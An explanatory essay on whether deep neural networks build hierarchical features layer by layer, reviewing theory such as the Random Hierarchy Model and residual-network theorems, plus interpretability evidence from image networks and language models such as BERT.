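# Do deep networks learn hierarchical representations, and can those be read and relied on?

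## What early deep learning claimed about layers

Deep learning is machine learning with artificial neural networks that have many layers. Such a network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and puts out other numbers, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Each layer in between turns the numbers it receives into new ones and passes them on. In the early 2010s, the researchers who made deep learning famous claimed that early layers pick out simple properties of the input, that later layers combine these into more abstract ones, and that nobody has to design any of these properties by hand. The best-known version of this claim is in a review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) in *Nature*.

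### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron, or unit, is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. For inputs x_1, x_2, … and weights w_1, w_2, …, the sum (leaving out a constant that most networks add) is

z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + …

and the neuron's output, its activation, is f(z). The usual f in the 2010s was the rectified linear unit, f(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a set of neurons that work side by side on the output of the layer before, and a hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output. Without the kink in f, depth would be pointless: a stack of linear operations amounts to a single linear operation, as Bengio, Courville and Vincent point out in *Representation Learning* (2012).

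A layer's representation of an input is the pattern of activations that encodes it. A feature is a property of the input that some part of the representation tracks, such as an edge, a wheel or the topic of a sentence.

Training sets the weights. In the commonest case it needs a large collection of examples with known answers. The network computes its outputs for a small batch of them, and an objective function measures the error, the distance between those outputs and the right answers. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight grew by a tiny amount. It does so with the chain rule of calculus, starting at the output and moving down one layer at a time. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step against it:

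new w = w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here E is the error and η the size of the step. The procedure repeats over many batches until the error stops falling.

End-to-end training means adjusting all layers together on one objective, instead of designing some stages by hand. The objective scores only the final output and doesn't specify that the second layer should detect corners or the fifth layer faces, so any orderly progression inside the network has to arise because it helps lower the error.

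### Convolutional networks

The account of layers developed from work on image recognition, particularly with convolutional networks. In these networks, each neuron takes its input from a small patch of the layer below, and neurons at different positions share one set of weights, called a filter. The filter in effect slides across the image and produces a map of where its pattern occurs. LeCun and colleagues justify this design by noting that neighbouring pixels tend to vary together and form local patterns, and that a pattern found in one part of an image could appear in any other. Pooling layers then merge neighbouring outputs, typically by keeping the largest, so that small shifts in position make little difference in higher layers.

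A neuron's receptive field is the region of the original image that can affect it, and this region grows with depth. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, calculate its size for 3×3 filters. A first-layer neuron covers 3×3 pixels. A second-layer neuron covers a 3×3 patch of first-layer neurons, whose overlapping fields together span 5×5 pixels, and a third-layer neuron covers 7×7. A single layer of 7×7 filters would cover the same region as the three-layer stack, but with C input maps and C output maps it would need 49C² weights instead of 27C², and it would apply the non-linear function once instead of three times. Simonyan and Zisserman also replaced each pair of 3×3 layers in one of their networks with a single 5×5 layer, which left the receptive field unchanged. The share of images that the network got wrong on its first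 guess was then 7% higher, so the extra depth had done more than enlarge the receptive field.

The growing receptive field makes a progression from edges to objects plausible but doesn't guarantee it. A first-layer neuron that covers nine pixels cannot represent a dog, but a later neuron with a wide field may still respond to a texture. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) also found that influence inside the field follows a bell curve, and that the effective field takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one.

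Adding more layers soon stopped improving accuracy. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) tested networks on ImageNet, a benchmark of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They found that a plain network of 34 layers made more errors than one of 18 layers (28.5% against 27.9%). It also did worse on its own training data, so overfitting could not be the reason. They then had each block of layers compute a correction, F(x), and add it to the block's input, x, to give the output y = F(x) + x. This change reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.0% and made networks of up to 152 layers trainable. They still described depth as enriching the "levels" of features, but they also found that the learned corrections were generally small, which fits less easily with the idea that each layer builds a new level.

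### Transformers and the residual stream

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design used by today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then uses attention to add information from other tokens to each vector, and a feed-forward network to process each vector separately.

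The first part is attention, which moves information between positions in the text. Each position produces three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. How well a position's query matches each key determines the weight given to the corresponding value. The weights sum to one, and the position receives the weighted sum of the values. In a model that writes text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The second part is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. In the original transformer, it expanded a vector of 512 numbers to 2,048 hidden units, applied the rectified linear function and reduced the result back to 512 numbers. Researchers who refer to a neuron in a transformer usually mean one of these hidden units.

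Both parts add their output to what is already there, just as the blocks of a residual network do. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the steps, which combine into one line:

h_(l+1) = h_l + a_l + m_l

The residual stream entering layer l is h_l, which has one vector for each token. The layer's attention computes its output, a_l, from h_l. The MLP then computes its output, m_l, from h_l + a_l, the stream as updated by attention. Attention and the MLP each rescale their input to a standard size first. The stream begins as the token vectors, h_0, and after the last layer the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token.

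The equation does not fit every transformer. Vaswani and colleagues rescaled the stream itself after each addition, so it was no longer a plain sum. Later designs rescaled the input to each part instead. Some current models also carry more than one stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that keeps four in parallel. At each layer, the model combines the four streams into one input, distributes the layer's output back across them, and mixes them with one another. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most methods for interpreting networks assume a single stream and do not directly apply to models with several.

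Transformers remove one reason to expect early layers to represent only small, local features. Attention can connect distant positions in the very first layer, so early layers are not limited by a receptive field that widens slowly with depth. It remains open whether later layers build on earlier ones. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing what is there, so it can be useful in two ways. It can compose features that earlier layers wrote into the stream to compute something new, or it can refine an estimate that is already present by making a small correction. The architecture allows both, and any mixture. Csordás and colleagues ask whether deeper language models compose more features into computations that a shallow model could not perform, or spread the same kinds of computation over more layers.

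### The claim and what it replaced

Before deep learning became standard, an image-recognition system typically had two stages. Experts designed a feature extractor, a program that turned pixels into measurements they expected to be useful, and a simple classifier then learned to sort images by those measurements. Designing the extractor by hand was called feature engineering. LeCun and colleagues explain why this was necessary. Two photographs of a Samoyed, a white wolf-like dog, may differ in nearly every pixel if pose and setting differ, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds may look almost identical pixel by pixel. A simple classifier working on raw pixels cannot group the two Samoyeds together while separating the Samoyed from the wolf. It needs features that are sensitive to the difference between dog and wolf but not to pose or background.

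In a review that circulated in 2012 and appeared in a journal in 2013, Bengio and colleagues called feature engineering labor-intensive and saw the need for it as a weakness of learning algorithms, which could not find such features themselves. Their review also contains an earlier form of the claim about layers. They assumed that people can define useful concepts about the world in terms of other concepts, in a hierarchy with the more abstract ones higher up. They gave two reasons why a deep network suits such a world. It can re-use a simple feature in many complex ones, which makes it exponentially more compact than a shallow network for some families of functions. Depth can also "potentially lead to progressively more abstract features", where abstract means, roughly, insensitive to most local changes in the input. They hoped, too, that learned representations would separate the factors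 behind an image, such as an object's shape, its material and the light falling on it, and would be much more robust as a result.

By then, results from the ImageNet competition supported the argument. A system with shallow, hand-built encodings won in 2011. In 2012, a deep convolutional network won and lowered the best error rate from 26.1% to 15.3%. An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the system's five best guesses.

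In a 2015 review in *Nature*, LeCun and colleagues described how a deep network represents an image layer by layer. The first layer typically represents edges at particular orientations and places in the image. The second detects motifs, which are arrangements of edges, and tolerates small variations in where the edges lie. The third may assemble motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of parts. LeCun and colleagues considered it most important that "these layers of features are not designed by human engineers" but come from a general-purpose learning procedure. They also argued that many natural signals are hierarchies of this kind, as when sounds make up syllables, syllables make up words, and words make up sentences.

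The 2012 review gave much of its space to training a network one layer at a time on unlabelled data before the final training with labels. By 2015 this pretraining had turned out to matter only for small data sets, so end-to-end training had to produce the hierarchy on its own. Whether it did was an empirical question, but the famous passage, which hedges with "typically" and "may", cites no experiment. People usually had visualizations of learned filters in mind as evidence. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton still wrote that they believe deep networks excel because features in one layer combine in many different ways into more abstract features in the next.

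### Five assumptions

The claim contains several statements, and evidence for one of them is often taken as evidence for all. It helps to pull them apart.

| Assumption | What it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from raw data | Training finds the features; engineers do not supply them. | Useful features that disappear once engineers remove the structure they built in |
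| Increasing abstraction | Later layers hold features further removed from the details of the input. | Abstract properties that are as easy to extract from early layers as from late ones |
| Composition | Later layers compute new features from the results of earlier ones. | Later layers that carry on much as before when researchers remove earlier ones |
| Readable units | Single neurons, or other parts that researchers can isolate, each track one property a person can name. | Parts that respond to several unrelated things, with no better parts to be found |
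| Reliable features | Learned features keep working when irrelevant conditions change. | Errors that multiply when only the background, the lighting or the source of the data changes |

The 2015 review makes the first three claims explicitly. Readability is closer to an assumption. If a network contains edge detectors and part detectors, someone who inspects it ought to be able to find them, and LeCun and colleagues write that each active component of a learned word vector can be interpreted as a separate feature of the word. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions, is one way this assumption can fail. On reliability, the review describes networks of 5 to 20 layers that can tell a Samoyed from a white wolf and yet be insensitive to background, pose, lighting and surrounding objects. LeCun and colleagues later conceded in *Deep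 Learning for AI* that the performance of the best systems tends to drop when they leave the laboratory for the field.

In the original account, the assumptions support one another because composition produces abstraction, and abstraction produces insensitivity to irrelevant detail. But they need not hold together. A network could compose its features through dozens of layers and end up with intermediate results that no human language has a word for. Another network might contain a neuron that responds only to snow. That neuron would be readable, but a network that relied on it to tell wolves from Samoyeds would fail on wolves photographed in summer. Abstraction could also increase without meaningful composition, if every layer only refined the same rough guess. And engineers could set the first layer's edge filters by hand and train the rest, which would violate the first assumption but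 not the other four.

Researchers who have looked inside trained networks hold roughly three views. Some think networks do learn a hierarchy, building abstract features from simpler ones layer by layer. Others think most layers in a modern network do similar work, each making a small correction to an existing estimate or adding one more rough estimate to an average. The most sceptical think good performance reveals little about a network's representation, which may be disorganized, or organized around cues that people would never use.

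## The view that networks learn a real hierarchy

Supporters of this view argue, as the 2012 and 2015 reviews did, that much of the world consists of parts within parts, and that a network that can detect a part can reuse that ability to detect every larger thing that contains it. A deep network can do this by using one or a few layers for each level of parts. They think gradient descent finds this arrangement because the data have the same structure.

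Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, explain why the data must have some exploitable structure. A learner that relies only on similar inputs tending to have similar answers needs training examples close to every input it might be given, so the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of independent ways in which inputs vary. By one estimate, ImageNet photographs vary in about 50 such ways, so this learner would need more than 10^20 photographs. ImageNet has about 10^7, yet networks still learn the task. A hierarchy of parts could explain why depth helps them. Other kinds of structure, such as an answer that depends on only a few combinations of the input numbers or changes only smoothly as the input changes, don't explain this, because shallow methods can exploit them too.

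### The Random Hierarchy Model

To study this idea, Cagnetta and colleagues invented a family of artificial tasks whose structure they knew completely, the Random Hierarchy Model. It generates inputs from the top down:

1. Pick a class label, one of n_c.
2. Replace the label with a string of s high-level symbols. Each label has m different strings to choose from. In a picture, the symbols might stand for a face, a body and a background.
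3. Replace each of those symbols with s symbols from the level below, again choosing at random among the m expansions that belong to the symbol. A face becomes eyes, nose and mouth.
4. Continue until there have been L rounds of replacement. The string at the bottom, which has d = s^L symbols, is the input.

The researchers draw the production rules (the lists of permitted expansions) at random once for each task and keep them fixed. No two symbols on a level share an expansion, so someone who knew the rules could work back from any input to its label. The network is trained only on bottom strings and their labels, without the rules or the symbols in between. Expansions of the same symbol are interchangeable, and Cagnetta and colleagues call them synonyms.

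One of their experiments used these settings:

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | n_c | 8 |
| Expansions of each symbol | m | 8 |
| Symbols in each expansion | s | 2 |
| Levels | L | 3 |
| Symbols in each level's vocabulary | v | 8 |
| Length of the input | d = s^L | 8 |

A label can expand in 8 ways. The two resulting symbols can each expand in 8 ways, and so can the four symbols after that, so each class has 8 × 8² × 8⁴ = 8⁷ = 2,097,152 different inputs. With eight classes there are 16,777,216. The general formula is

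P_max = n_c · m^((d−1)/(s−1))

Here it gives 8⁸, which is the number of all possible strings of eight symbols from a vocabulary of eight.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on samples of increasing size. They counted a task as learned once the error on new inputs fell below a tenth of the error from guessing, which in this example means below 8.75%. For convolutional networks with L + 1 layers, the number of training examples needed was approximately

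P* ≈ n_c · m^L

In the example, the formula gives 8 × 8³ = 4,096 training examples, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. This figure is only a guide, because the formula describes how the requirement scales when m is large. The advantage grows quickly with depth. A fourth level would double the input to 16 symbols and raise the number of possible inputs to about 281 trillion, but the formula would give a requirement of only 32,768 examples.

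Networks with a single hidden layer did far worse. In tests with two-level tasks, the number of examples they needed rose in proportion to P_max, so they had to be trained on a sizeable fraction of all possible examples. Deep networks without convolution succeeded much as the convolutional ones did, so the result doesn't depend on building the tree into the architecture. But depth alone was not enough. Deep networks failed, even when their layers matched the tree exactly, in a training regime where the weights barely move and the network learns no new features.

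### How a network finds out that two expansions mean the same

A network could solve the task by reversing the process. It would replace each pair of input symbols with its parent, leaving four symbols, then repeat this to get two, then one. The difficulty is learning which pairs are synonyms, which the network has to infer from the class labels.

Take one pair of symbols in one position of the input. Count how often inputs with that pair there belong to a given class:

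f(class | pair) = (examples of the class with the pair) / (all examples with the pair)

Synonyms have the same parent, and the choice between them is random, so it carries no information about the class. With unlimited data, synonyms therefore have the same f. Pairs with different parents almost always have different values of f, because the random rules make some high-level symbols more common in some classes than in others.

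In a limited sample, chance fluctuations hide these differences. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that the relative size of the true differences is about (m^L/(mv))^(−1/2), and that of the fluctuations in a sample of P examples is about (P/(n_c·m·v))^(−1/2). The two are equal when P = n_c·m^L, the same number that the training experiments gave. In the worked example, 4,096 examples contain about 8 for each combination of a class and a pair. Counts of about 8 fluctuate by about 1/√8, or 35%, which is also about the size of the true differences.

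Gradient descent does this counting implicitly. In a simplified two-layer network whose input is a single pair, the first training step changes the weights for each pair by an amount that depends only on how often the pair occurs with each class. Synonyms receive nearly the same change, so the hidden layer learns to respond to them almost identically. Cagnetta and colleagues tested deep networks by swapping synonyms in the input and measuring how much each layer's activations changed. After enough training examples, the second layer and those above it were insensitive to swaps at the lowest level, the third layer and those above it were also insensitive to swaps one level up, and so on. This is a hierarchical representation in the strict sense, and it appeared at the same number of training examples as the drop in test error.

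In a control experiment, Cagnetta and colleagues kept the tree but arranged the rules so that every pair was equally common in every class. Deep networks then performed close to chance, in some cases after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. A hierarchy in the data is therefore not enough for deep networks to learn the task. Small parts of the input must also give some evidence of the class on their own, as a patch of fur suggests an animal.

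Cagnetta and colleagues applied the formula to CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, using L = 3 and m between 5 and 15. The formula gives between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. However, they chose values that seemed reasonable rather than measuring them in the photographs, so the agreement is only mild support.

The formula rested on experiments and approximate arguments until Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the model from roughly m^L examples. Their network groups the input symbols exactly as the tree does and trains one layer at a time. It learns substitutes for the rules that work equally well for the next layer, since the rules themselves generally can't be recovered from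 the labels alone. The proof does not establish that shallow networks must fail.

### A theorem about residual networks

*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proves that residual networks can learn a much wider class of hierarchical tasks. In these tasks, each input carries many labels, arranged in levels from basic ones such as "curved line" to complex ones such as "leaf". A first-level label is a simple function of the input, and each higher label is a simple function of labels on the level below. "Simple" means that a polynomial of low degree is positive when the label applies and negative when it doesn't. The training algorithm receives all the labels but not their levels.

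Each block of the network computes

output = x + W_2 · σ(W_1 x + b)

where σ is the non-linear function. The weights W_1 and b are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only W_2. Because W_2 starts at zero, an untrained block passes its input through unchanged. The algorithm trains the first block on all the labels, moves on to the second, and so on upwards.

The proof works one level at a time. The first block gets the first-level labels right, because a trained combination of enough random neurons can approximate any low-degree polynomial. Its predictions may still be weak, say 0.1 where the correct value is 1. A second-level label that is a simple function of the correct values may not be a simple function of these weak predictions, so each of the next blocks shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor. Once the predictions are close enough, one more block gets the second-level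 labels right, and the same steps repeat for the next level.

Training time and the number of examples grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Earlier theorems of this kind covered functions that a fairly shallow circuit could compute. Daniely's class includes functions that need very deep circuits. Any function computed by a polynomial-size circuit can be one of the labels if the right simpler labels accompany it.

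The theorem supports the hierarchical view, but most of the blocks in its construction only sharpen existing predictions. Even in the most favourable case, with just 1,000 training examples, the stated condition requires almost 300 blocks per level, and only one of them builds anything new. Daniely considers the bounds far from optimal. Still, the paper describes each layer as both learning a representation and refining the output of the one before.

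Daniely argues that real data comes with such convenient labels because people provide them. People can't write down how they recognize a car, but they can point out wheels, windows and dark areas, and the internet contains an enormous number of such descriptions at every level of difficulty. Daniely models the brain as a circuit and each extra label as a majority vote over a random selection of its parts. In this model, a learnable hierarchy almost certainly emerges when there are enough labels.

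Both the Random Hierarchy Model and Daniely's theorem make strong assumptions about data. The model assumes a perfectly regular tree, with parts that never overlap, change position or look ambiguous, but in a photograph the same short edge may belong to a wheel or a window. Daniely's theorem allows much messier hierarchies but requires every example to come with all the labels that apply to it, whereas a training photograph usually has one. Ren and colleagues point out that these extra labels in effect give the training algorithm the intermediate results. It is not known whether gradient descent on a neural network would succeed with one label per example, and Daniely lists the existence of such hierarchies in real data as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

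The proofs by Daniely and by Ren and colleagues also assume that the network is trained one layer at a time. Engineers instead train networks end to end, which may work better. *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels? (2019)* analyses a residual network whose layers learn together, with lower layers passing simple features to higher ones, and notes that training the lower layer first and then freezing it could not give the same result. A follow-up, *Backward Feature Correction* (2020), describes how the features in the lower layers also become more accurate as the higher layers learn.

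### Evidence from image networks

These results show that networks can learn a hierarchy from suitable data. To find out whether they do so with photographs, researchers had to look inside trained networks. Zeiler and Fergus (2014), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found the image patches that most strongly activated a given filter and traced the activation back through the layers to the pixels responsible. Second-layer filters responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and third-layer filters responded to textures such as mesh. Fourth-layer filters responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer filters to whole objects in varying poses. LeCun and colleagues described a similar progression a year later. But a filter's strongest activations reveal only part of its behaviour, and a person had to decide what the patches had in common.

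Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced that judgement with a count in *Network Dissection*. They assembled images in which people had outlined about 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, parts and objects. For each filter, they marked the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared those regions with the outlines. If the overlap exceeded 4% of the combined area, the filter counted as a detector for the concept. Detectors for colours and textures dominated the early layers, and detectors for objects and parts became more common in the later ones. The trend is clear and doesn't rely on hand-picked examples, though 4% is a low threshold for calling a filter a detector.

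Neither method can show composition, because a fifth-layer filter might respond to dogs without using the part detectors below it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the weights that connect neurons in InceptionV1, an ImageNet network. They found that curve detectors draw on simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before and feed detectors for more complex shapes in the layer after. A car detector higher up receives input from detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. The window detector excites the car detector when windows appear in the upper part of the car detector's receptive field and inhibits it when they appear in the lower part. The wheel detector does the reverse. Later work has reinterpreted this circuit, but the weights have the arrangement that composition predicts.

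Olah and colleagues also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how it works, and the resulting neuron behaved much like the learned one. This is stronger evidence than a visualization, because a wrong account would probably have produced a neuron that didn't work. However, they examined only a small number of circuits in one network, and chose them partly because they were understandable.

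In *How Transferable Are Features in Deep Neural Networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested how general each layer's features are. They split the ImageNet classes into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first n layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify the other half. The first two layers transferred with almost no loss in accuracy, but accuracy declined as they copied more layers.

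Part of that decline had nothing to do with specialization. When Yosinski and colleagues froze the lower layers of a network and retrained the upper ones on the same classes as before, accuracy also dropped if the split was in the middle of the network. Neighbouring layers had evidently adapted to each other, and retraining one side alone could not restore that adaptation. Specialization was the main cause of the loss only near the top. The experiment therefore supports the view that early layers are general and late ones specific, but it also shows that later layers trained separately cannot always make full use of features from the middle.

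In *Hierarchical Nucleation in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues studied how deep networks, including one with 152 layers, arrange whole classes. They tracked which ImageNet photographs had similar activations at each layer. The early layers removed differences that were irrelevant to the classes. Clusters then formed for broad groups of related classes and divided into narrower groups. Clusters for single classes appeared abruptly, and only near the output.

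Cagnetta and colleagues cite this result alongside Zeiler and Fergus's as something their model helps to explain, but the two results describe different hierarchies. Zeiler and Fergus found a progression from small parts to whole objects, while Doimo and colleagues found one from general categories to specific ones. A network that moves from "some kind of animal" to "Samoyed" could simply be narrowing its classification.

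### A language pipeline inside BERT

Before neural networks became standard, language software usually worked in fixed stages. It labelled each word's part of speech, analysed the grammar, found names, identified who did what to whom (semantic roles), and worked out which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for these stages in BERT, a transformer that Google had trained mainly to fill in missing words.

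They used probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations while the network itself stays frozen. For each task they trained one probe on the initial word vectors, another on those plus the first layer, and so on upwards. If Δ(l) is the improvement in score from adding layer l, the average layer at which the answer becomes available is

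E = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

They also gave a probe access to all layers and recorded how much weight it learned to put on each. Both measures produced the traditional order: parts of speech first, then two kinds of grammatical structure, then semantic roles, then coreference.

Tenney and colleagues cautioned that the order was an average over many sentences, and that many answers were available long before the average layer. Probes could identify 89% of the parts of speech correctly from the initial word vectors alone. For many tasks, most examples were solvable within the first seven of 24 layers, which the researchers attributed to shallow statistical cues. Individual sentences could also reverse the order. In one about a baseball player who "smoked toronto", probes on the early layers labeled Toronto a city. Once the probes could tell that Toronto was what the player had "smoked", the label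 changed to an organization, the sports team. Higher-level information had corrected a lower-level decision, which a classical pipeline doesn't allow.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the result and proposed another explanation. Some tasks involve words that are far apart, and BERT may need more layers to connect distant words whatever the task. When they grouped the test examples by this distance, the layer for finding grammatical dependencies was lower than the layer for classifying names in every group. But the order flipped if the test data contained only long dependencies and short names. By varying the mix of lengths, they could obtain 196 different orders for seven tasks.

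That is a small share of the 5,040 orders that seven tasks allow, so the kind of task still matters. But a higher average layer does not prove greater abstraction, because it may only reflect longer distances. The same confusion can arise in convolutional networks, where later layers cover larger regions of the input as well as computing more.

Other work supports a loose version of the order. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports a similar sequence in a Dutch model and a multilingual one, but finds that the information for a task is spread over many layers, with none containing all of it. The evidence is also narrow. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on grammatical knowledge in transformers. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results, and only 19% of the studies intervened on a model to see what changed.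 Interventions, such as those on circuits for two-step reasoning, give more direct evidence of whether one layer builds on another, because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tested the distinction between grammar and meaning in DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters. They compared pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, and pairs that were paraphrases of each other. Their similarity score is 0 if the two sets of activations are unrelated and 1 if they have the same nearest neighbours. For sentences with matching grammar, the score was above 0.7 in every layer when they kept word positions separate. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones, and clearly fell only at the last layer.

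Meaning becomes easier to find after grammar, as the pipeline predicts. But grammar doesn't fade as meaning emerges, so the layers don't simply replace one analysis with the next. Acevedo and colleagues could also partly separate the two. When they subtracted the direction shared by sentences with the same grammar, a probe's accuracy at identifying the grammatical pattern dropped from 85% to 10%, while the rate at which they could find a sentence's paraphrase among the three closest candidates rose slightly, from 85% to 90%. All the sentences had ten words or fewer, and the experiment examined how the model stores grammar and meaning, so it doesn't show whether the model uses grammar to work out meaning.

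### The best representations are often in the middle

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's last layer usually doesn't give the most useful summary of a text, as it should if abstraction increased all the way up. They used the activations of every layer in several models as summaries of texts in 32 tasks, such as sorting texts by topic or grouping similar ones. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway up. This happened in both transformers and Mamba, a model with a different architecture.

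Skean and colleagues also measured how many directions the activations spread over. For shares p_i of the total variation along each direction, the measure is an entropy,

S = −Σ p_i log p_i

which is low when a few directions account for most of the variation. In Pythia, a family of models that write text one token at a time, this entropy dipped in the middle layers and rose again towards the end. The dip was deeper in larger models and deepened as training went on, while the earliest layers changed little after the initial phase. Skean and colleagues take it as a sign that the middle layers filter out detail and keep what matters.

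Comparisons with the human brain give similar results. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes several studies in which activations from intermediate or mid-to-late layers best matched recordings of brain activity. In multilingual models, the similarity between representations of different languages grew until about three-quarters of the way through the network and then declined, which suggests that the first and last layers process particular languages and the layers between them represent concepts.

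In language models, abstraction increases from the early layers to the middle ones, but not all the way to the output. Early layers are poor at recognizing that two differently worded sentences mean the same thing, and middle layers are good at it. The last layers have to produce one particular word, whereas those of an image classifier have to produce something abstract, the name of a class.

Image transformers partly fit this explanation. Skean and colleagues tested five, and in four of them accuracy rose all the way to the last layer, as the original account of layers would predict. The fifth, AIM, did best in the middle layers. It predicts an image patch by patch, much as a language model predicts text, and Skean and colleagues conclude that this step-by-step prediction causes the pattern. But BERT's middle layers also beat its last, and BERT doesn't predict text step by step. The need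 to produce something concrete can't be the whole reason either, because BEiT, one of the four models that kept improving, learns by reconstructing missing patches.

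## The view that layers mostly refine and average

Some researchers think that most layers in real residual networks, like most of the blocks in Daniely's theorem, refine existing estimates, so extra depth improves accuracy without adding levels of abstraction. Their argument starts from the fact that a residual block adds its output to its input.

### A deep network as many short paths

Write y_0 for the input to the first block and f_i for the computation inside block i. The first block gives y_1 = y_0 + f_1(y_0). Substituting this into the equation for the next block gives

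y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))

Information can reach y_2 by four paths: around both blocks, through f_1 alone, through f_2 alone, or through both. Each further block doubles the number of paths, because every existing path can either go through the new block or skip it, so a network of n blocks has 2^n paths. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) proposed treating the network as a collection of these paths instead of one very deep network in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. The paths are not fully separate, because f_2 is non-linear and works on the sum of its inputs.

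Their main example had 110 layers in 54 blocks, which gives 2^54, or about 18 million billion, paths. The number of paths through exactly k blocks is the number of ways to get k heads in 54 coin tosses, so path lengths follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 27 and a standard deviation of √54/2, or about 3.7. More than 95% of the paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks, and only one passes through all 54.

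Veit and colleagues then deleted single blocks from the trained network, leaving only the route around them. In a 15-layer network of Simonyan and Zisserman's type, which has no such routes, deleting any layer reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to chance. In the residual network, deleting a block made no noticeable difference unless it was one of the few that shrink the image maps, and even then the effect was modest. Deleting ten blocks, which leaves one path in 1,024, raised the error from about 6% to about 20%. Error also rose gradually as they swapped more blocks around, although this put some later computations ahead of earlier ones. A committee of predictors also degrades gradually as it loses members, whereas a strict hierarchy would fail at the first deletion because every layer needs the result of the one before.

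To find out which paths matter for training, Veit and colleagues sent the gradient back along single paths and found that the amount reaching the input shrank roughly exponentially with path length. Very short paths carry a lot of gradient but are rare, so nearly all of the total came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks. These make up 0.45% of all paths, and most of the others are longer. They then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, so that the average path had 11.5 blocks. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% with ordinary training, which is not a statistically significant difference.

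These paths are short only compared with the full network. Each block has two layers, so a path through 5 to 17 blocks has 10 to 34 layers, and Zeiler and Fergus found the whole progression from corners to objects in five. The experiments therefore count against a hierarchy with 110 levels, but not against one with five or ten.

If training does not need long paths, a shallow network with more units per layer should do about as well as a deep one. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) describes a 14-layer network with ten parallel branches in each block. It misclassified 6.42% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 6.61% and 6.37% for two 110-layer residual networks with the same number of weights. An eight-layer version with 23 branches did worse, at 7.37%, so width can replace depth only up to a point.

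Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, gives a mathematical reason for the exchange. As the number of layers L grows, a residual network with random starting weights trains like a network with infinitely wide layers, however narrow its own layers are. This holds if the contribution of each layer shrinks suitably as L grows. After a fixed number of training steps, the gap between the two networks is at most of the order of

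1/L + 1/√(LM)

where M is the number of units per layer. The 1/L term is the cost of following a smooth path in L separate steps. The other term is a sampling error, like that of an opinion poll with LM respondents. Only the product LM matters for it, so doubling the number of layers reduces it exactly as much as doubling their width.

### Iterative estimation

The paths do not explain how a block can still work when a deletion has changed its input. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, offered an explanation. A residual network for images consists of a few stages. Representations keep the same size within a stage and change size between stages. Greff and colleagues proposed that all blocks in a stage estimate the same features: the first block makes a rough estimate, and the others improve it. If A_i is the value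 towards which feature i is converging, and a_i^k is its value after block k, then

E[a_i^k − A_i] = 0

where E is the average over inputs. An estimate may be wrong for any one image, but it is not systematically too high or too low. Deleting a block then gives the next block a slightly worse estimate of the same features, which it can still use. The account also explains why the blocks that change the size of the representation matter more.

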